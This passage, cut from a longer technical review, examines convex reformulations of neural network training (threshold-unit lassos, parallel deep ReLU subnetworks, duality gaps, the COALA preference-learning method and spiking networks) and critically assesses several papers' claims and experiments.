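A filter covers all the channels of its input, so the limit on the rank is the filter's area times the number of channels. A 3 by 3 filter has 9 weights on single-channel images and 27 on colour images. For 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, this difference raises the bound on the number of patterns from about $2\times10^{43}$ to about $3\times10^{128}$. With 64 channels, the filter has 576 weights and the bound is about $10^{2085}$. The small count depends on the filter having few weights, but the inputs to later layers often have many channels.

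*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of activation patterns by assuming that most weights are zero. Suppose each unit uses only two of 100 inputs. There are 4,950 pairs of inputs, and 1,000 data points give at most 2,000 patterns for each pair. That makes at most 9.9 million patterns, compared with up to about $10^{139}$ for units that use all 100 inputs.

### Threshold units

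A threshold unit outputs either zero or a fixed amplitude, so its outputs on the data are a multiple of its activation pattern. Each pattern then needs only one coefficient instead of two blocks of $d$ variables, and the cone constraints disappear. Let $A$ be the matrix whose $P$ columns are the patterns. Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions*, prove that training with weight decay has the same optimal value as

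$$\min_{c}\;\frac12\|Ac-y\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}|c_i|$$

if the network has at least $m^*$ units, where $m^*$ is again at most $n+1$. This is a lasso, a group lasso whose blocks are single numbers. The hidden weights drop out of the penalty because shrinking them does not change a threshold unit's output.

The problem is even simpler if all $2^n$ patterns occur. For example, adding the patterns 111, 101 and 100 gives the fitted values $(3,1,2)$. The coefficients total 3, the largest fitted value, and no combination has a smaller total because the coefficients of the patterns that include the first point must add up to at least 3. In general, the penalty is $\beta$ times the sum of the largest positive fitted value and the size of the most negative one. With the labels $(3,1,2)$ and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal fit is $(2.5,1,2)$, so the penalty reduces only the largest value.

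For a single hidden layer, linearly independent data points are enough for this, as we saw earlier. (Ergen and colleagues also write that all patterns occur once the network has $n+2$ units, but the patterns available to one unit do not depend on how many units there are.)

Gradient descent cannot train threshold units directly, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, replaces the threshold with the identity function when computing gradients. Ergen and colleagues compared this method and three variants with the lasso on 13 data sets. The lasso had the highest test accuracy on six and tied for the highest on three. On CIFAR-10 it took 9 seconds, compared with at least 83 for the other methods. The lasso runs used randomly sampled patterns, so the theorem does not guarantee that they reached the global optimum.

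The lasso also does not determine the hidden weights within each pattern cone. All choices within a cone give the same fit to the training data but can give different predictions on other inputs. Ergen and colleagues had to choose the weights using rules from outside the convex problem.

### Patterns in a second hidden layer

A second layer can produce patterns that the first layer cannot. Ergen and colleagues give an example with the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$. As with the inputs 0, 1 and 2 in the first section, a single unit with a bias cannot produce the patterns 010 or 101. If two first-layer units have the patterns 110 and 011, their sum on the three inputs is 1, 2 and 1. A second-layer unit that is on when this sum exceeds 1.5 then has the pattern 010, and reversing its weights and bias gives 101. With two units in the first layer, the second layer can produce all eight patterns.

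Ergen and colleagues state that a deep threshold network with $L$ layers produces all $2^n$ patterns once some layer has width of order $\sqrt n/L$. This condition seems too weak. If the input dimension is fixed and every layer has this width, the network has only about $n/L$ weights for large $n$. As we saw earlier, a threshold network with $W$ weights has VC dimension at most of order $W\log W$ at any depth. When $L$ is much larger than $\log n$, this is less than the $n$ needed to produce every pattern. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves a version that requires wider layers, in which two hidden layers of width at least $n$ produce every pattern on inputs in general position.

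Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, count second-layer patterns for ReLU networks made of separate subnetworks whose outputs are added. Each subnetwork has $m_1$ first-layer units, which feed a single second-layer unit. As in the two-layer case, we can absorb the sizes of the later weights into the first-layer weight vectors, which become $v_1,\dots,v_{m_1}$. Let $s_j=\pm1$ be the sign of the weight from first-layer unit $j$ to the second layer, and let $D_j$ be the unit's pattern matrix. On the data, the second-layer unit receives

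$$\sum_{j=1}^{m_1}s_jD_jXv_j$$

With the first-layer patterns fixed, this is linear in the vectors $v_j$. The second-layer unit therefore behaves like a first-layer unit whose data matrix consists of the matrices $s_jD_jX$ side by side. The rank of this matrix is at most $m_1r$.

There are $(2P)^{m_1}$ ways to choose the signs and first-layer patterns, and each choice allows at most $R_0(n,m_1r)$ second-layer patterns. For 100 points in the plane and two first-layer units, the product is $400^2\times323{,}600$, or about $5.2\times10^{10}$.

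We can improve this bound by putting all the hyperplanes into one arrangement. At a given data point, the second-layer unit's input depends on whether only the first, only the second or both first-layer units are on. Each point therefore gives three hyperplanes, including the two where the first-layer units switch, for a total of 300. These divide the four-dimensional weight space into at most 8.9 million cells. The four choices of signs raise the bound to 36 million.

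By the same argument, for fixed $m_1$ the count grows no faster than $n^{m_1r}$, the order that Ergen and Pilanci state. In their bound for deeper networks, each further layer multiplies the exponent by the width of the previous layer. With rank 10 and ten units per layer, the exponents for the first three layers are 10, 100 and 1,000.

### A convex program for parallel subnetworks

Once we fix the signs and all the patterns in a subnetwork, its outputs on the data are linear in $v_1,\dots,v_{m_1}$, and the patterns become linear inequalities on these vectors. We can then merge two subnetworks with the same signs and patterns by adding their vectors, as we merged two units in the two-layer problem. The convex program has one block of $m_1d$ variables for each combination of signs and patterns. By Carathéodory's theorem, $n+1$ subnetworks are enough.

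The inequality for the second-layer pattern must apply to the sum of the first-layer contributions, as it does in *Path Regularization* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021). *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* instead applies it to each contribution separately, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling and reduces the program to the one for two-layer networks.

They attribute the earlier program's limited power to its single second-layer unit per subnetwork, but the cause is the separate inequalities. Fu's network represents $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ with only one second-layer unit, and no network with a single hidden layer can represent this function. *Path Regularization* also allows $m_2$ second-layer units in each subnetwork, but the program is the same as for one unit with $\beta/\sqrt{m_2}$ in place of $\beta$, because the subnetwork with the smallest penalty has $m_2$ identical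 second-layer units.

Ordinary weight decay on all layers would not give a convex problem. Consider a chain of three weights whose product is $t$. The smallest possible value of half the sum of their squares is $1.5\,t^{2/3}$, which is 0 for $t=0$, about 3.78 for $t=4$ and 6 for $t=8$. The middle value is above the average of the other two, so the penalty is not convex in $t$. The convex program requires a penalty that doubles when a subnetwork's output doubles. The three papers on parallel ReLU networks achieve this in different ways:

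- *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* limits the total length of each subnetwork's first-layer weights to 1 and applies weight decay to the other two layers.
- *Path Regularization* multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, adds up the squares of these products, and takes the square root of the sum for each subnetwork.
- Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, raise the length of each layer's weights to a power equal to the number of layers, so a three-layer subnetwork has cubes instead of squares.

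Other changes to a network alter the penalty. With several outputs, each unit or subnetwork has a vector of output weights. The penalty uses the length of this vector, so it tends to remove a unit from all outputs at once. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's inputs to a standard spread over the data, and the penalty then depends on the spread of those inputs instead of the length of the weight vector. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) penalises the steepness of the function and allows the same pattern to appear more than once in the program.

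In a test on five data points, the convex program in *Path Regularization* reached a training objective of 0.0007 in 4.9 seconds. Five SGD runs ended between 0.0027 and 0.0239 with five subnetworks, and between 0.0008 and 0.0009 with 40.

### Standard deep networks

In a standard deep network, all second-layer units share the same first-layer units. The vectors $v_j$ that different second-layer units receive from one first-layer unit must therefore be parallel, and this constraint is not convex. Using separate subnetworks, each with its own first layer, removes this constraint.

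The formulas of Wang and colleagues show the difference for three-layer linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Suppose a network has to copy two inputs to two outputs. The total length of its first-layer weights is at most 1, and so is the length of each second-layer unit's incoming weight vector. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the second-layer units' output weight vectors. For a standard network, the smallest penalty is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, while the dual problem has the value 2. Two subnetworks that each copy one input reach 2, because each has its own allowance for the first layer. (Wang and colleagues state that the gap disappears when all the singular values of the fitted map are equal. Here they both equal 1, and the formulas still give a gap.)

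Wang and colleagues prove that standard three-layer ReLU networks have no duality gap if the data have rank 1. They leave other data and greater depths open. They also prove that parallel ReLU networks have no duality gap at any depth. *Path Regularization* derives an explicit convex program for parallel networks, but only for three layers.

Ergen and Pilanci describe standard networks as a special case of parallel ones, with a single subnetwork. But the convex theorem can require as many as $n+1$ subnetworks, so it does not generally apply to standard deep networks.

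A network with a duality gap may still have a convex formulation. The result of Wang and colleagues concerns only the dual described above, although the paper on spiking networks cites it for the claim that networks without parallel branches have no convex formulation. For linear networks, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) instead uses optimisation over completely positive matrices, which is convex but NP-hard in general.

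### Preference learning for language models

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, by Miria Feng and Mert Pilanci, applies the two-layer program to human preferences between language-model responses. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model to make the preferred responses more likely relative to a fixed copy of the model.

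Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, adds a small ReLU network on top of a language model and trains only that network. The network takes the language model's internal features as inputs and learns to recognise preferred responses. The first stage of training solves the group lasso with sampled activation patterns, and the second adjusts only the output weights.

In the first stage, the error relative to the optimum of the sampled problem shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of iterations. Feng and Pilanci cite Kim and Pilanci to call the difference between this optimum and that of the full problem negligible, but Kim and Pilanci's guarantee covers Gaussian data and allows a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the second stage, Feng and Pilanci prove a rate of $1/k^2$ for accelerated gradient descent, but their algorithm uses AdamW. These guarantees apply to the small network's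 score for a comparison between responses, not to the text that the language model writes.

The experiments cover six language models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the method's answer above GPT-4's, adjusted for length. ORPO is a preference method that needs no second copy of the model, and SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations.

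| Method | EduFeedback | IMDb | UltraFeedback | Computation on EduFeedback (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COALA | 40.9 | 27.6 | 20.6 | 1,805 |
| DPO | 40.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 10,253 |
| ORPO | 23.9 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 12,353 |
| SFT | 10.9 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 2,851 |

COALA ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other methods ran on a 40 GB GPU. In a blind survey of 107 people, respondents chose COALA's answers 39% of the time on EduFeedback, compared with 29% for DPO's.

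GPT-4o generated the conversations between students and tutors in EduFeedback. A rule labels the tutor's first reply as preferred and the next as rejected, so the labels measure directness more than human preference. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of convexity, because leaving the language model unchanged saves computation too. Training the same small network on the same features with ordinary gradient descent would test that benefit.

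### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network send pulses over time. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, a unit adds its inputs to a stored potential that leaks between time steps. When the potential crosses a threshold, the unit fires and its potential drops. At the final time step, each unit in the last hidden layer either fires or does not fire on each of the $n$ training sequences, so its outputs again form a pattern of $n$ bits.

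*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* proves that training parallel spiking subnetworks with weight decay has the same optimal value as a lasso over these patterns. At most $n+1$ subnetworks are needed. The leak, reset and earlier spikes affect the optimum only by determining which patterns can occur. The theorem assumes the firing threshold can scale with the input weights. Shrinking the hidden weights then lowers the penalty without changing the spikes, so a network can usually get arbitrarily close to the optimal value without reaching it.

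In wide enough networks with two hidden layers, all $2^n$ patterns can occur, so the method samples them by fixing the hidden weights. Solving the convex problem then trains only the output weights. For shallow networks, including parallel subnetworks with one wide hidden layer and a single spiking output unit, the paper bounds the loss from sampling.

This loss can be large. With labels $1$ and $-1$, the full set of patterns can fit the data exactly using coefficients whose sizes add up to 2. For 200 data points, the total was 23.9 times as large with 400 patterns sampled from parallel subnetworks, and 10 times as large with 3,200. For 600 points, it was 21.9 times as large even with 4,800 patterns.

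The paper compares the convex method with two others. Surrogate-gradient training replaces the spike function with a smooth one when computing gradients. The reservoir method keeps the recurrent network fixed and trains only a linear output layer. The table shows test accuracy for the best version of each method.

| Task | Convex | Surrogate gradients | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 2 | 0.954 | 0.542 | 0.904 |
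| Addition, base 3 | 0.366 | 0.238 | 0.407 |
| Addition, base 5 | 0.232 | 0.178 | 0.357 |
| XOR of first and last input, 6 steps | 1.000 | 0.737 | 1.000 |
| XOR of first and last input, 14 steps | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| MNIST as a sequence | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.508 |

The solver came within $10^{-6}$ of the optimum for the sampled patterns in every run, so the low accuracies were not caused by a failure to solve the convex problem. The results depend heavily on where the patterns come from. The best convex results on base-2 addition and MNIST used hidden weights from surrogate-gradient training, which is non-convex. The MNIST result also used an analogue output instead of the theorem's binary patterns.
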